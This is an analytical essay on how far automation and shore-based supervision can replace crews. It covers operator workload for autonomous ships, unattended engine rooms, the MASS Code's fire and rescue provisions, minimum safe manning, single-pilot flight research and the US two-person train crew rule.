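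### How many ships can one person watch?

The proposed number of ships per operator varies with the traffic. MUNIN, an early European research project, envisaged six in the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters and probably one during mooring, according to Porathe. One company told Man and Persson that it imagined two navigators and an engineer supervising four to six ferries together. CHIRP's rule for uncrewed vessels allows the person at the controls to steer only one at a time, although a master may command several.

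An operator supervising several ships may find that two need help at once. Suppose each ship needs help on average once every two hours, and each time it takes the operator six minutes. In any six minutes, each ship makes an average of 0.05 calls. If the operator has three ships and is busy with one, the other two make an average of 0.1 calls before the operator is free. The chance that neither calls is e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 90 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent. For *n* ships, that chance is 1 − e<sup>−0.05(*n* − 1)</sup>.

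| Ships | Chance that another ship calls while the operator is busy | Chance that at least two others call |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | – |
| 3 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 22% | 2% |
| 10 | 36% | 7% |

About once in an eight-hour shift, an operator supervising three ships is helping one when another needs help. With ten ships, this happens about 14 times, and the operator is busy for roughly half the shift. The second ship waits three minutes on average, and at 15 knots it travels three-quarters of a nautical mile in that time.

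The last column shows why centres want a backup. If a second person can take the next call, both are overloaded only when at least two other ships call within the same six minutes. SINTEF describes such an arrangement for the Norwegian ships, in which a second shore crew takes over when several have problems at once. One centre that Man and Persson visited hands the rest of the fleet to a backup operator whenever something critical happens on one ship. People there thought this might stop working with a larger fleet. A backup operator who hasn't been following the other ships will also need time to catch up.

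These figures assume that calls are independent, arrive at random and all take six minutes. A centre can improve on them by staggering ships' arrivals if ships need help mainly when they enter port, and Porathe suggests planning each operator's shift around the expected traffic.

Storms and network failures increase the risk of overload because they affect many ships at once. If one call in 20 comes from an event that makes every ship call at the same time, the chance of overload with three ships and a backup rises from 0.2 per cent to about 5 per cent. Similarly, the Viking Sky had several generators to protect it if one broke down, but the rough sea affected them all. A backup operator who uses the same network as the first offers no protection when that network fails.

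The calculation also leaves out the effects of switching between ships. Mariners told Man and Persson that an operator can carry an assumption from one ship to another, for example by remembering the wrong battery level or the wrong nearby vessel. Such switching may be one reason people in the canal experiment did worse with three ferries. The calculation also excludes cases where a ship doesn't alert the operator because its system has missed a fishing boat. An operator who supervises more ships has less time to look for that boat.

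### What the trials have measured

The companies and funders behind these trials usually chose the routes and published the results themselves. Most have reported that a voyage succeeded or that a regulator approved the next step, but very few have reported how often a person had to intervene. For example, gCaptain's *Fish Farm Support Vessel Completes Complex Autonomous Voyage in Norway* reports that the shore captain and engineer "occasionally" controlled the vessel during a 160-mile autonomous voyage, which does not specify how many times they intervened.

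One of the few figures comes from Hokuren Maru No. 2, which made three voyages of three days each between Hitachi and Kushiro in October 2023 with its normal crew on duty. The Maritime Executive's *K Line Car Carrier Completes Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Voyages* (2023) reports that the navigation system operated for about 96 per cent of the time in the areas where it was meant to run. If it was meant to run for the whole voyage, it was off for almost three hours each time. This could have been a single planned stop, or 29 interruptions of six minutes each, which would keep a shore operator far busier. The figure also leaves out times when the system was running but a person noticed something it had missed.

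A crew aboard makes a trial safer but its results harder to interpret. If an officer on the bridge sees a problem and tells the shore centre, the operator there may respond in time even if they could not have detected the problem alone. To learn whether the shore centre could manage without the officer, a company would have to record who noticed each problem first. It could also ask the bridge crew to wait before speaking when that was safe.

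Even a long run without accidents is limited evidence of safety. Yara Birkeland makes about two and a half trips a week, or 130 a year. A year without a serious failure would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that such failures happen on fewer than about one trip in 43. Interventions are much more common than accidents, so a few months of records could show how often people ashore have to act and whether they do so in time. None of the operators appears to have published such records.

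## On call aboard: repair, fire and rescue

Staff in a shore centre can't change a fuel filter or pull a swimmer out of the water, however well they supervise the ship. That work needs someone aboard, though not necessarily someone keeping a watch. A person on call doesn't have to monitor the ship, but must be reachable, fit to work and close enough to respond when an alarm sounds or a colleague calls. They may be asleep in a cabin, unable to keep a lookout, and still reach a broken pump within minutes.

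### Engine rooms without a watch

Ships' engineers have worked this way for more than half a century. *Unattended Machinery Spaces in Ships* (Gray, 1968) discussed which safety features an unattended engine room needed. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) gave governments a common standard. It counted an engine room as unattended once the watchkeeper could no longer use sight, smell, touch and hearing to detect trouble. An engineer in a control room next door did not count as attending the machinery unless the room had a proper view of it and someone physically inspected it during the watch. The MASS Code is far looser, since a flag state may treat a remote operations centre as part of the machinery space.

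In exchange for the engineer's absence, the ship needed equipment to replace the engineer's senses and first reactions:

- fire detectors with emergency power, and alarms that both the bridge and the responsible engineer would notice
- alarms for water collecting in the bottom of the hull, and for a pump that ran more often than expected
- control of the propeller from the bridge, with a separate emergency stop
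- automatic shutdown after a serious fault, such as a loss of lubricating oil
- standby generators and pumps that started by themselves

Some provisions allowed for the time an engineer takes to arrive. The wells that collect water from small leaks should be able to hold more than normally collects during the longest period without an engineer. When placing the controls for underwater valves, shipbuilders should account for the time a person would need to reach them in a flood. The MASS Code's phrase "ample time" is not tied to the ship's layout in this way.

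In all of this, IMO assumed that qualified people would be available to answer alarms. It recommended carrying enough of them to man the engine room again if the alarms or controls failed. Binding rules followed on 1 September 1984, when amendments to SOLAS entered into force. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84* (1984) informed American shipowners of the amendments.

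Most major classification societies already had rules for running ships with unattended engine rooms when the Thorshammer became the first turbine tanker that Det Norske Veritas approved for it, according to *The Periodically Unattended Engine Room on the TT Thorshammer*. Owners also had a financial motive. In the United States, they first used automation to win approval for smaller crews on existing ships (Maritime Reporter, 2020). The equipment still needs regular checks, and the Dutch government requires evidence that crews test it every four months.

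Decades of routine use show that unattended engine rooms are workable. It would take a comparison of similar ships over the same years to show whether fires and breakdowns are more or less common in them than in engine rooms with an engineer on watch.

### An empty bridge in the open ocean

In June 2026 Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its autonomous navigation company Avikus, and the classification society ABS agreed to study a similar arrangement for the bridge. Their "conditional unmanned bridge" is for a 325,000-deadweight-tonne Polaris ore carrier that spends much of its time far from land. Officers would leave the bridge only in defined low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). One aim is to save working hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris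 Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*.

When they signed, the partners had not settled the exact conditions or how fast an officer must respond. Polaris is to use data from its own ships, including crews' response times, to work out both. This is a better basis than a promise of ample time, but response times from officers already on the bridge would not show how long someone takes to get there from bed.

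An earlier German project, B ZERO, aimed to leave the bridge empty for up to eight hours. Fraunhofer CML, a research centre that helped develop it, expected officers to do other work then, so they would be awake. Wróbel and colleagues, who surveyed masters about takeover times, compare an on-call crew with duty engineers, who can rest in their cabins while formally on watch.

If an officer may sleep, the response time has to include the time needed to become fully alert. In March 2021 the captain of a towing vessel in Louisiana took over the watch before dawn, after four and a half hours' sleep. Less than 30 minutes after the captain woke, the barges the vessel was pushing struck a lock gate. US investigators said the accident highlighted the danger of sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel on waking, according to Nautilus Federation's *Mariners warned on the dangers of sleep inertia*.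 The accident suggests that a woken officer needs time to become alert as well as time to reach the bridge, though one case doesn't establish how long the grogginess lasts.

The table shows how far a ship making 15 knots travels during a delay. The ship then needs more room to turn.

| Time from call to decision | Towards a nearly stationary boat | Towards a ship approaching at 15 knots |
|---|---|---|
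| 3 minutes, about the average that masters gave for an emergency | 0.75 nautical miles | 1.5 nautical miles |
| 10 minutes, the longest that any master gave | 2.5 nautical miles | 5 nautical miles |
| 30 minutes, if the officer wakes slowly | 7.5 nautical miles | 15 nautical miles |

A navigation system can often give ten minutes' warning of a large ship, because radar detects it from many miles away, but it may give no warning of a small wooden boat. Such boats are rarer in the open ocean, but nobody would notice one if the bridge were empty.

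Delay is less dangerous with engine faults because many of them have a safe automatic response. A standby pump starts or the engine shuts down, and in open water the ship can drift until the engineer arrives. Under the 1971 recommendation, if the remote controls failed, the propeller was to keep its last speed and direction until someone took control locally. That is a reasonable default when engine controls fail, but it is dangerous on a collision course. Engine alarms also measure known quantities, such as oil pressure, whereas a navigation system has to find and identify whatever is in the water.

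The difference narrows near land, where a ship without power can drift onto rocks. For such emergencies, IMO recommended a way to override the main engine's automatic protective shutdown from the bridge, so that a person can decide whether to risk the engine to save the ship.

The unmanned bridge also faces a legal obstacle, because STCW allows engineers, but not the officer of the watch, to be on call. A flag state could allow a shore centre to keep the watch while the bridge is empty, but the company would then save fewer working hours.

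### Repair, flooding and towing

When nobody is aboard, designers have to find substitutes for work a crew would do by hand. The right-hand column shows what the IMO's MASS Code provides for.

| Job | What people aboard can do | What the Code provides for |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Inspect the fault and replace the part | Backup machinery, and qualified people "on board or remotely" to find the cause and correct it |
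| Flooding | Find the leak, plug it or reroute pipes | A system that reports flooded compartments, assesses stability and suggests what to do |
| Anchoring | Release the anchor by hand | An anchor that works remotely or automatically in emergencies and fallback states |
| Towing | Pass a line to a tug and make it fast | Emergency towing gear that works remotely or automatically if there is no other quick way to deploy it |

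The Code is most concrete about anchoring and towing, where the ship needs a few predictable movements. For repair, it relies largely on backup machinery. A second pump is enough if the first breaks, but dirty fuel can clog the filters of both, and then someone has to change them. An engineer ashore can restart a system or switch to a backup but can't replace a leaking seal.

The flooding provisions have a similar limit. They give an operator good information about a leak but no means of stopping it beyond what SOLAS already requires. Wróbel, Krata and Montewka observe in *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels Design* that an unmanned ship's survival depends on how well its designers anticipated the accident and possibly on how well its remote systems work. A crew can sometimes improvise in an accident the designers did not anticipate.

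### Fire

In July 2010 a chemical in a container exploded aboard the Charlotte Maersk, three hours after the ship left Malaysia for Oman. Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017), in *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels on maritime transportation*, describe how the whole crew fought the fire by rigging hoses, cooling the most vital spots and releasing carbon dioxide into the holds below. The crew took 24 hours to get the fire under control, with help from other ships and a firefighting aeroplane, and later had to open containers to put out small fires inside. The ship lost about 160 containers, and one crew member suffered breathing problems from the smoke.

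Under Chapter 20 of the MASS Code, a shore operator would have had good information about such a fire. The ship should have one means of detecting a fire and an independent means of confirming it, in place of sending someone to look. Operators should be able to locate the fire, track the smoke and the temperature in adjacent spaces, and control each fixed extinguishing system separately. They should also monitor the ship's stability during firefighting, because the water used to fight a fire can make a ship unstable.

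The chapter contains no substitute for a person who can drag a hose to an awkward place or open a container. Its provisions for keeping the ship under control or putting it into a fallback state cover a fire in a single compartment, but not one that spreads through stacks of containers. The ship should be able to give outside firefighters information and stay in contact with them, but the Code sets no limit on how far away they may be. A flag state could add one by restricting a ship that carries dangerous cargo with no one aboard to waters that firefighters can reach quickly.

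An empty ship also has an advantage when fighting a fire with carbon dioxide. The gas can suffocate people, so a crew has to account for everyone before releasing it. In some of the fires that Wróbel and colleagues studied, the crew delayed the release because someone was missing or dead. With nobody aboard, an operator could release the gas as soon as the fire was confirmed and the compartment closed.

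### People in the water

The duty to help people in distress remains when a ship has no crew, and under chapter 21 it falls on the master, who may be ashore. The ship should have its own plan for giving assistance. People should be able to use its rescue equipment safely without a crew, and the ship should have somewhere safe for survivors to stay until they reach land.

These provisions could work for people who can climb a ladder. Someone unconscious or weak from cold needs another person to lift them out of the water and look after them, and the chapter does not specify how an empty ship should do either. Footnotes refer designers to IMO's guidance on recovering people and on cold-water survival. The provision on rescue equipment sets no expected performance, so an inspector has no stated test for whether an exhausted swimmer could use the equipment.

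A flag state may also waive chapters in this part of the Code, depending on how the ship will operate. Waiving chapter 21 would not cancel the master's duty under SOLAS, so a master ashore could be required to help survivors while commanding a ship with no suitable means of doing so. The ship could still report the survivors' position and stay nearby with its lights on. That might be enough if a lifeboat is an hour away, but not in mid-ocean, where the uncrewed ship may be the only one within reach.

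### A hundred accidents without a crew

Wróbel and colleagues used the Charlotte Maersk as the worked example in a larger study of 100 accident reports involving 119 vessels. For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely with nobody aboard and, assuming it had still happened, whether the outcome would have been better or worse.

For the first question, they sorted the causes into 21 categories, such as faulty hardware or poor planning, and judged how removing the crew would affect each. For the second, they judged that an outcome would have been worse without a crew if, for example, the crew had needed to enter a closed space, reconfigure equipment by hand or rescue people from another ship. They judged that it would have been milder if people had died or been seriously hurt, or if the crew's presence had restricted the response. Where both applied, they weighed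 one against the other.

They judged that 47 of the accidents would have been less likely without a crew and 16 more likely. The gain came almost entirely from navigation.

| Accident | Number | Less likely | More likely | Outcome without a crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 18 needed the crew to work with outside helpers |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | No different in 11 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | Worse in 16, better in 5 |
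| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | Worse in 6, better in 2 |

The study supports treating the bridge separately from the rest of the ship. The case for replacing people is strongest where accidents come from inattention and weakest once a fire or flood has started. The crew found one dangerous cargo leak only because someone smelled it.

The exact percentages deserve much less weight. The researchers assumed that the control system would detect unexpected situations "in ample time", which excludes cases like the fishing boat that the radar discards. They acknowledge that their rules also made it easier to record a worse outcome than a better one. They rated uncertainty as low for only about 30 per cent of their judgements.

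The result also depends on the mix of accidents. Groundings and collisions made up 52 per cent of the sample but 73 per cent of accidents in the worldwide figures the researchers cite. Reweighting their results to the worldwide mix raises the share of accidents that become less likely from 47 to about 60 per cent. But de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda (2021), in *The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea*, found that navigation caused 44 per cent of serious accidents in a different database. With that figure, the share is about 42 per cent.

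De Vos and colleagues did not test the 2017 estimate. They declined to predict how many accidents autonomous ships would have, because nobody had yet shown how reliable such ships were in daily use. A test would compare crewed and uncrewed cargo ships on similar routes, but too few uncrewed ones exist so far.

Companies may already hold some of the missing evidence, because international safety rules require them to report near misses, as Hansa (2021) points out. These reports are not public, so Wróbel and colleagues could not use them. A flag state deciding whether to remove an on-call engineer could ask the company for its reports and count how often an engineer had to do something by hand that no remote system could have done.

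### The people who get hurt

People aboard can fight a fire but can also die in it. De Vos and colleagues estimated how much this risk to the crew matters, using 14,887 serious accidents to cargo, fishing and service ships between 2000 and 2018, which killed 3,306 people. They compared removing the crew without changing the number of accidents with keeping the crew and preventing every collision, grounding and similar accident.

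| Ships affected | Lives saved a year by removing the crew | Lives saved a year by perfect navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo ships under 120 metres | 83 | 22 |
| All cargo ships | 121 | 27 |

Removing the crews of all cargo ships would cut deaths by 69.5 per cent, while perfect navigation would cut them by 15.7 per cent. The gap is large because most deaths happen in ways that better navigation would not prevent, such as when a ship sinks in heavy weather or catches fire. The estimate omits people who fall overboard or die in other accidents at work. Such accidents accounted for 308 of the 696 deaths that Europe's maritime safety agency recorded from 2011 to 2018, so the true benefit of removing crews is probably larger.

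This is a strong argument against keeping people aboard just as a precaution. A mandatory crew has to prevent enough harm to justify the danger to its members, and saving cargo alone would hardly be enough.

The calculation is less complete for people outside the crew. It leaves out those whom crews rescue from other vessels, and a single crowded boat can carry more than 121 people. It also assumes that fires and machinery failures would be as frequent without a crew, although Wróbel and colleagues expected poorer maintenance to make some more likely. A burning tanker with no crew can still pollute a coast or endanger the firefighters who board it. Repair teams visiting uncrewed ships will also face some danger, especially if they have to board at sea.

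Keeping a few people on call is a compromise between these risks. If a crew falls from 20 to three and the danger to each person stays the same, expected deaths fall by 85 per cent. Three people can change a filter or help a survivor up a ladder, but they probably couldn't have fought the fire that the Charlotte Maersk's whole crew fought, and they might be in more danger if they tried. If a flag state wants the crew to fight fires, it therefore has to require enough people to do so. Otherwise, it has to plan for the few aboard to leave the ship safely.

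## Crew numbers and the second person

A flag state that wants a crew able to fight fires has to specify how many people that requires, because the manning document is a list of posts. A larger crew is often safer, but an extra person helps only by doing something useful that the others can't. People also have reasons besides safety for wanting the number to stay high.

### How a ship gets its number

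The owner makes the first proposal. In Antigua and Barbuda, for example, the owner or manager fills in an application form, according to AB Registry's *Safe Manning*. The owner and the flag state are supposed to follow IMO's *Principles of Minimum Safe Manning*, a 2011 resolution numbered A.1047(27). Under one of its annexes, *Responsibilities in the application of principles of minimum safe manning*, the company submits a proposal, and the flag state evaluates it and should require changes if it can't approve it. The crew has to be able to do its duties and still comply with the limits on hours of work and rest.

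The Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning* points out that there is no formula for turning these principles into a crew. The flag state should consider how many people the ship needs at peak workload rather than on an average day. Under the Luxembourg Maritime Administration's *Minimum Safe Manning Document*, the number should cover all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, from routine maintenance to accidents and pollution.

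The owner is a sensible choice to propose the crew because it knows the ship and its trade. But it also pays the wages, and can register the ship elsewhere if it dislikes the flag state's decision. A flag state that insists on ten people where a rival accepts eight risks losing the ship and its fees. This incentive doesn't prove that flag states give in, and owners also choose flags for other reasons, such as tax. Without a formula for crew numbers, though, outsiders will struggle to tell a lenient approval from a reasonable one.

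### What one more officer changes

The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 limits a seafarer's hours in one of two ways, as DatamarNews' *Three-Year Study Exposes Gaps in Work/Rest Compliance at Sea* explains. The seafarer either works at most 14 hours in any 24 and 72 in any seven days, or gets the minimum rest that the watchkeeping standards also require. The required 77 hours of rest leave 91 of the week's 168 hours for work, 19 more than the 72-hour limit allows.

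The table shows how much time officers have for other work if they divide the navigational watch equally and the ship is always under way.

| Officers sharing the watch | Watch per officer per week | Left under the 72-hour limit | Left under the 91-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84 hours | None | 7 hours |
| 3 | 56 hours | 16 hours | 35 hours |
| 4 | 42 hours | 30 hours | 49 hours |

With two officers and the looser limit, each has seven hours a week for cargo work, drills, repairs and paperwork. If the ship calls at two ports in a week and each call adds five hours' work for each officer, both will break the limit. On small ships, one of the two is often the master, who also has to run the rest of the ship. A third officer would give each of them five times as many hours for this other work, while a fourth would add much less, so the ships with the smallest crews gain the most from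 one more person.

A ship's records of work and rest, which the seafarer signs with the master or another authorised person, could show a flag state that it had approved too small a crew, but these records are unreliable. *A culture of adjustment* (2020), a World Maritime University study by Baumler and three colleagues, examined how the rules on hours work in practice. It confirmed earlier research suggesting that false recording is widespread, according to Marine Link's *Report Highlights Regulators' Failure to Protect Seafarers* (2020). *Quantifying an inconvenient truth*, by Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues (2024), later put numbers to what seafarers report. For a related doctoral dissertation, Bhatia surveyed 6,304 seafarers.

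Surveys like these can't give an exact rate of falsification, because people with more to complain about may be more likely to answer. The ITF Seafarers' Trust, a charity linked to a federation of transport unions, also paid for the research. But seafarers gain little personally by admitting that they signed a false record.

False records can hide a crew shortage as well as individual breaches. Suppose a crew is one person short, so its members work too long and adjust the records to avoid trouble. The flag state then sees a ship that meets the limits with its present crew, and has no reason to ask for more people. The shortage can go uncorrected for years, and the owner can even cite the records when proposing the same number for a sister ship.

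In *An inconvenient truth on working hours*, Higginbottom argues that the two reports make a formidable case for reviewing minimum manning. They do, but they don't establish how many more people a ship needs. More people may also not cure every kind of tiredness. Cardiff University's *Fatigue, anxiety and no access to medical care* describes fatigue that persists despite better monitoring of hours. It also describes senior officers who sleep badly because they are anxious about work, and an extra deckhand would do little to help them.

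### When a second person adds a check

Officers who share the work can also check each other. Engineers call this redundancy, meaning that a second component can do the job if the first fails. A second person adds a check only if they can notice the first person's error and act on it in time, and are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

Any of these conditions can fail on its own. The chief engineer and the cook were on the Solong's bridge for part of the time its master was probably not keeping a lookout, but that was not their job. The Kairit's lookout could easily have noticed that the chief officer was asleep, but was away on a safety round. Two officers reading the same display will both miss a fishing boat that the navigation system has filtered out.

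A shared cause of failure also limits how much adding people helps. Suppose each checker catches nine errors in ten, except errors that come from something that makes every checker fail at once, such as a faulty display. If *s* is the share of errors with such a cause, and *n* checkers otherwise fail independently, the share of errors that nobody catches is *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Errors with a shared cause | Missed with one checker | Missed with two checkers |
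|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 19% | 11% |
| 30% | 37% | 31% |

These figures are invented to illustrate when adding people is worthwhile. If errors have no shared cause, the second checker catches nine-tenths of those the first misses. If three errors in ten have a shared cause, the second checker catches only about a sixth of those the first misses. The company would do better to give its one checker a separate source of information, such as the unfiltered radar picture.

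The calculation leaves out how people behave when they know someone else is checking. Each may take less care, assuming that the other is watching. Training and a clear division of duties can prevent this, but a crew rule can't.

### A second person in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings airliner left the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Within days, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot stepped out, a flight attendant would usually come in.

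In 2016 EASA relaxed this advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. Critics, including pilots' associations, had argued that it created new risks because the cockpit door stayed open longer while people changed places, at moments a hijacker could predict, and more people had access to the cockpit. Airlines could also address the original danger in other ways, such as supporting pilots' mental health.

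A flight attendant is a better check on a pilot's collapse than on a deliberate crash. If the remaining pilot collapses, the attendant is unlikely to collapse too and can let the other pilot back in. If the pilot means to crash, the attendant may still manage to open the door, but might recognise the danger late, and the pilot might be stronger. So the measure offered real protection, though less than the words "two people" suggest. Deliberate crashes are so rare that no airline could have measured whether the benefit outweighed the added risk from opening the door, so the decision had to rest on judgement both when EASA gave the advice and when it relaxed it.

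### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise while the other flies alone, so that long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots. Airlines already allow a pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. Under the proposal, the other pilot would be alone for two hours or more.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined for EASA whether having one pilot fly while the other rests could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. They worked through about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change in each. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of European pilots and two sets of simulator experiments.

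*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the experiments on workload and decisions, which ran over nine days in September 2024 in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one scenario, each crew faced a passenger whose illness got worse, and in another, the failure of two hydraulic systems. The pilot at the controls had to decide when to call back the resting pilot. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after the call, but the procedure then barred them from acting or helping with decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

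The resting pilots had not actually slept. They waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar, and they knew that the flight would go wrong. The experiment therefore tested the effects of separation and an imposed delay, but not of waking up. The researchers acknowledge that they also had too few crews to estimate how often any problem would occur.

One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected this after the second pilot came back and they worked through the options together. This is only one case, but it is the sort of error a second person can catch. Most pilots also found it hard to follow the recovery period, and several called it unrealistic, which is understandable because a captain who walks into a cockpit full of warnings will want to help.

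The final report adds results from a separate experiment on fatigue and sleep in an A320 simulator. Four-fifths of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Yet crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. This is some evidence for the concept, but few people took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Earlier research suggests that the effects of waking can last up to 35 minutes.

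Rutten and colleagues also compared ways to notice that a pilot is incapacitated. In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, averaging a minute and a half. If a flight attendant looks in every 15 minutes instead, a pilot who collapses at a random moment will wait an average of seven and a half minutes. Cameras and other sensors could react sooner, but the researchers found none that matched a colleague, who can see that someone is sweating or giving odd commands and can ask what is wrong.

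A second pilot is not perfectly independent of the first, because both may be tired from the same schedule. Pilots who answered the survey described falling asleep or seeing a colleague do so. But the second pilot is trained for the same job and sits within reach of the controls, and so meets the other conditions well. The resting pilot in the new concept has the same training and is probably less tired, but can't notice anything while asleep in a bunk.

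The researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, which is a weaker claim than that the concept is more dangerous. They could not assess how well the systems meant to replace the second pilot would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. EASA accepted the conclusion, noting that it was based on today's cockpits. EASA's rulemaking will now focus on developing better cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, and it will consider new arrangements only if that technology is first shown to be beneficial on those flights.

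### Two people on a train

EASA asked for evidence before allowing a smaller crew. In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) took much the same approach to trains, but it had to defend its rule in court. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) records that the agency had little statistical evidence.

Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, usually an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the train and deals with problems. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. But the accident prompted FRA to look at one-person crews, and in 2016 it proposed a minimum of two.

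Even then, FRA admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were less safe. In 2019 it cited the lack of data as a reason to withdraw the proposal, and it tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. Another federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, partly because FRA had not answered the safety concerns people had raised. FRA then tried again and issued *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* in April 2024.

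The rule requires two people by default but allows one in several cases. Small and regional railroads can continue one-person operations that are at least two years old, and can start new ones that carry no hazardous cargo, if they notify FRA and take certain precautions. One precaution is an alerter, which sounds an alarm when the engineer does nothing for a while and applies the brakes if there is still no response, whereas a ship's watch alarm can only call other people. The largest railroads need FRA's approval for any one-person crew, and have to show that it would be at least as safe as a two-person crew.

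FRA justified the rule by pointing to freight trains that had grown to nearly three miles long and to the rate of accidents caused by human factors, which had risen by more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022. It cited research it had sponsored on how engineers and conductors think and work together, and noted that automatic systems that prevent collisions and speeding were new and sometimes failed. It also relied on first-hand accounts from railway workers and others. In one, an engineer sounded the horn and bell at a small child on the track without effect, and the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and saved the child.

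The accident trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest railroads already ran their main lines with at least two people, so human error was rising even though most trains had a second person aboard. FRA had no figures linking the increase to crew size, and Judge Branch observed in her dissent that the agency had not identified a single accident caused by a one-person crew.

The personal accounts are better evidence, but many of them concern hands-on work. Conductors set hand brakes, help emergency services and separate cars to open a blocked crossing for an ambulance. None of these tasks requires the conductor to notice an engineer's mistake. The court's majority remarked that, as far as it could tell, the rule doesn't require both people to be in the controlling cab. A conductor elsewhere on the train can still set a brake, but can't see that the engineer has misread a signal. The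 rule is well supported as a way to provide hands-on help, but as a check on the engineer it has the same gap as a manning document that requires a lookout aboard but not on the bridge.

The court upheld the rule on 11 August 2026 by two votes to one. The majority held that FRA had acted reasonably and that an agency doesn't have to wait for gold-standard data or a disaster. It did not decide whether two people are safer than one. Branch thought FRA had reversed its 2019 position on largely the same evidence without explaining why.

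As in the ship trials, a clean record would have been weak evidence. Suppose a serious accident happens once in a million trips with two people, and twice as often with one. The chance of completing 100,000 trips without a serious accident is 90 per cent with two people and still 82 per cent with one. The majority's case for precaution is therefore strong here.

But this is also a reason to collect better data on smaller failures. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that FRA record how many people were in the controlling cab at the time of an accident, which FRA's form did not include. The 2024 rule requires railroads with special approval to submit annual safety data on their one-person crews. Those reports will be much more useful if FRA can compare them with similar records from two-person crews on similar routes.

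FRA's cost estimate has a related weakness. It expected the rule to cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for applications and for meeting the conditions of exceptions. It counted no extra wages at the largest railroads, since they already used two people. The railroads objected that the wages they could otherwise save were the largest cost. The majority replied that nobody had shown that the rule would prevent those savings, since a railroad could still apply for approval. That is a fair legal answer, but as a matter of policy FRA can't count the safety benefit of keeping second people on trains without also counting their wages. The wage cost is substantial if the rule keeps second people who would otherwise go, and both the wage cost and any safety benefit are small if it changes few crews.

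The rule remains in force, though both sides want to change it. The Association of American Railroads has asked the government to repeal it, according to Railfanning's *AAR: Eliminate Federal Two-Man Crew Mandate*. BLET, the engineers' union, wants permanent protection for a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train. First Coast Railroad has asked for permission to use one-person crews, and FRA took public comments on the request until 14 May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026). How FRA handles such requests will show whether a railroad can meet the "as safe or safer" standard.

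### Jobs and public acceptance as aims

The railroads suggested in court that FRA had written its rule to please a political constituency, but the Eleventh Circuit dismissed this as speculation. A union representing train crews had joined the case on FRA's side, and more than 98.5 per cent of about 13,500 public comments had supported the proposed rule. Neither fact makes the safety argument wrong. A union can want to keep its members employed and still be right about hand brakes, and the railroads had a financial interest too.

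Pilots are in a similar position. ECA, the European pilots' association, opposes taking pilots off the flight deck and warns that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. Its members' jobs are at stake, but the conclusion of the EASA research rests on other grounds.

Protecting jobs is a reason to require a crew whether or not the crew improves safety. When a company removes a crew, the company and its customers get the savings, while the crew bears most of the loss. A seafarer of 50 with a licence for a job that no longer exists may have few other ways to earn as much. In countries that supply many of the world's seafarers, the wages they send home matter to many people outside their families. A crew requirement slows the change, which gives workers time to retrain or retire, and it gives them something to bargain with.

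Public acceptance is also a legitimate aim. People who live beside a railway bear some of the risk of a driverless train without sharing the savings, so they have a claim to be heard. Passengers may reasonably want to know that someone aboard shares their danger. However, comments sent to a regulator are a poor measure of public opinion, because the people with the most at stake are the most likely to write.

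Presenting a rule with these aims as a safety rule causes problems. A safety rule should end when a machine does the job better, whereas a rule that protects livelihoods should last until the people affected can find other work. If a government gives safety as the only purpose and the evidence on safety then changes, it can either drop the rule, which ends the workers' protection at once, or dispute the evidence. Both responses give people less reason to trust the next safety rule.

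Protecting people's livelihoods also doesn't require putting them in danger. Keeping them at sea only to give them work would expose them to the risks that de Vos and colleagues counted. That is a poor way to look after them if a job ashore would support them equally well.

Defenders of mixed motives argue that governments often neglect to compensate workers who lose out to new technology, so a crew rule may be the only protection they can get. A promise of retraining is worth little if nobody funds it. This argument has some force. It supports funding the change, setting a timetable for it, and keeping the rule in the meantime, but it doesn't support exaggerating what the second person does for safety.

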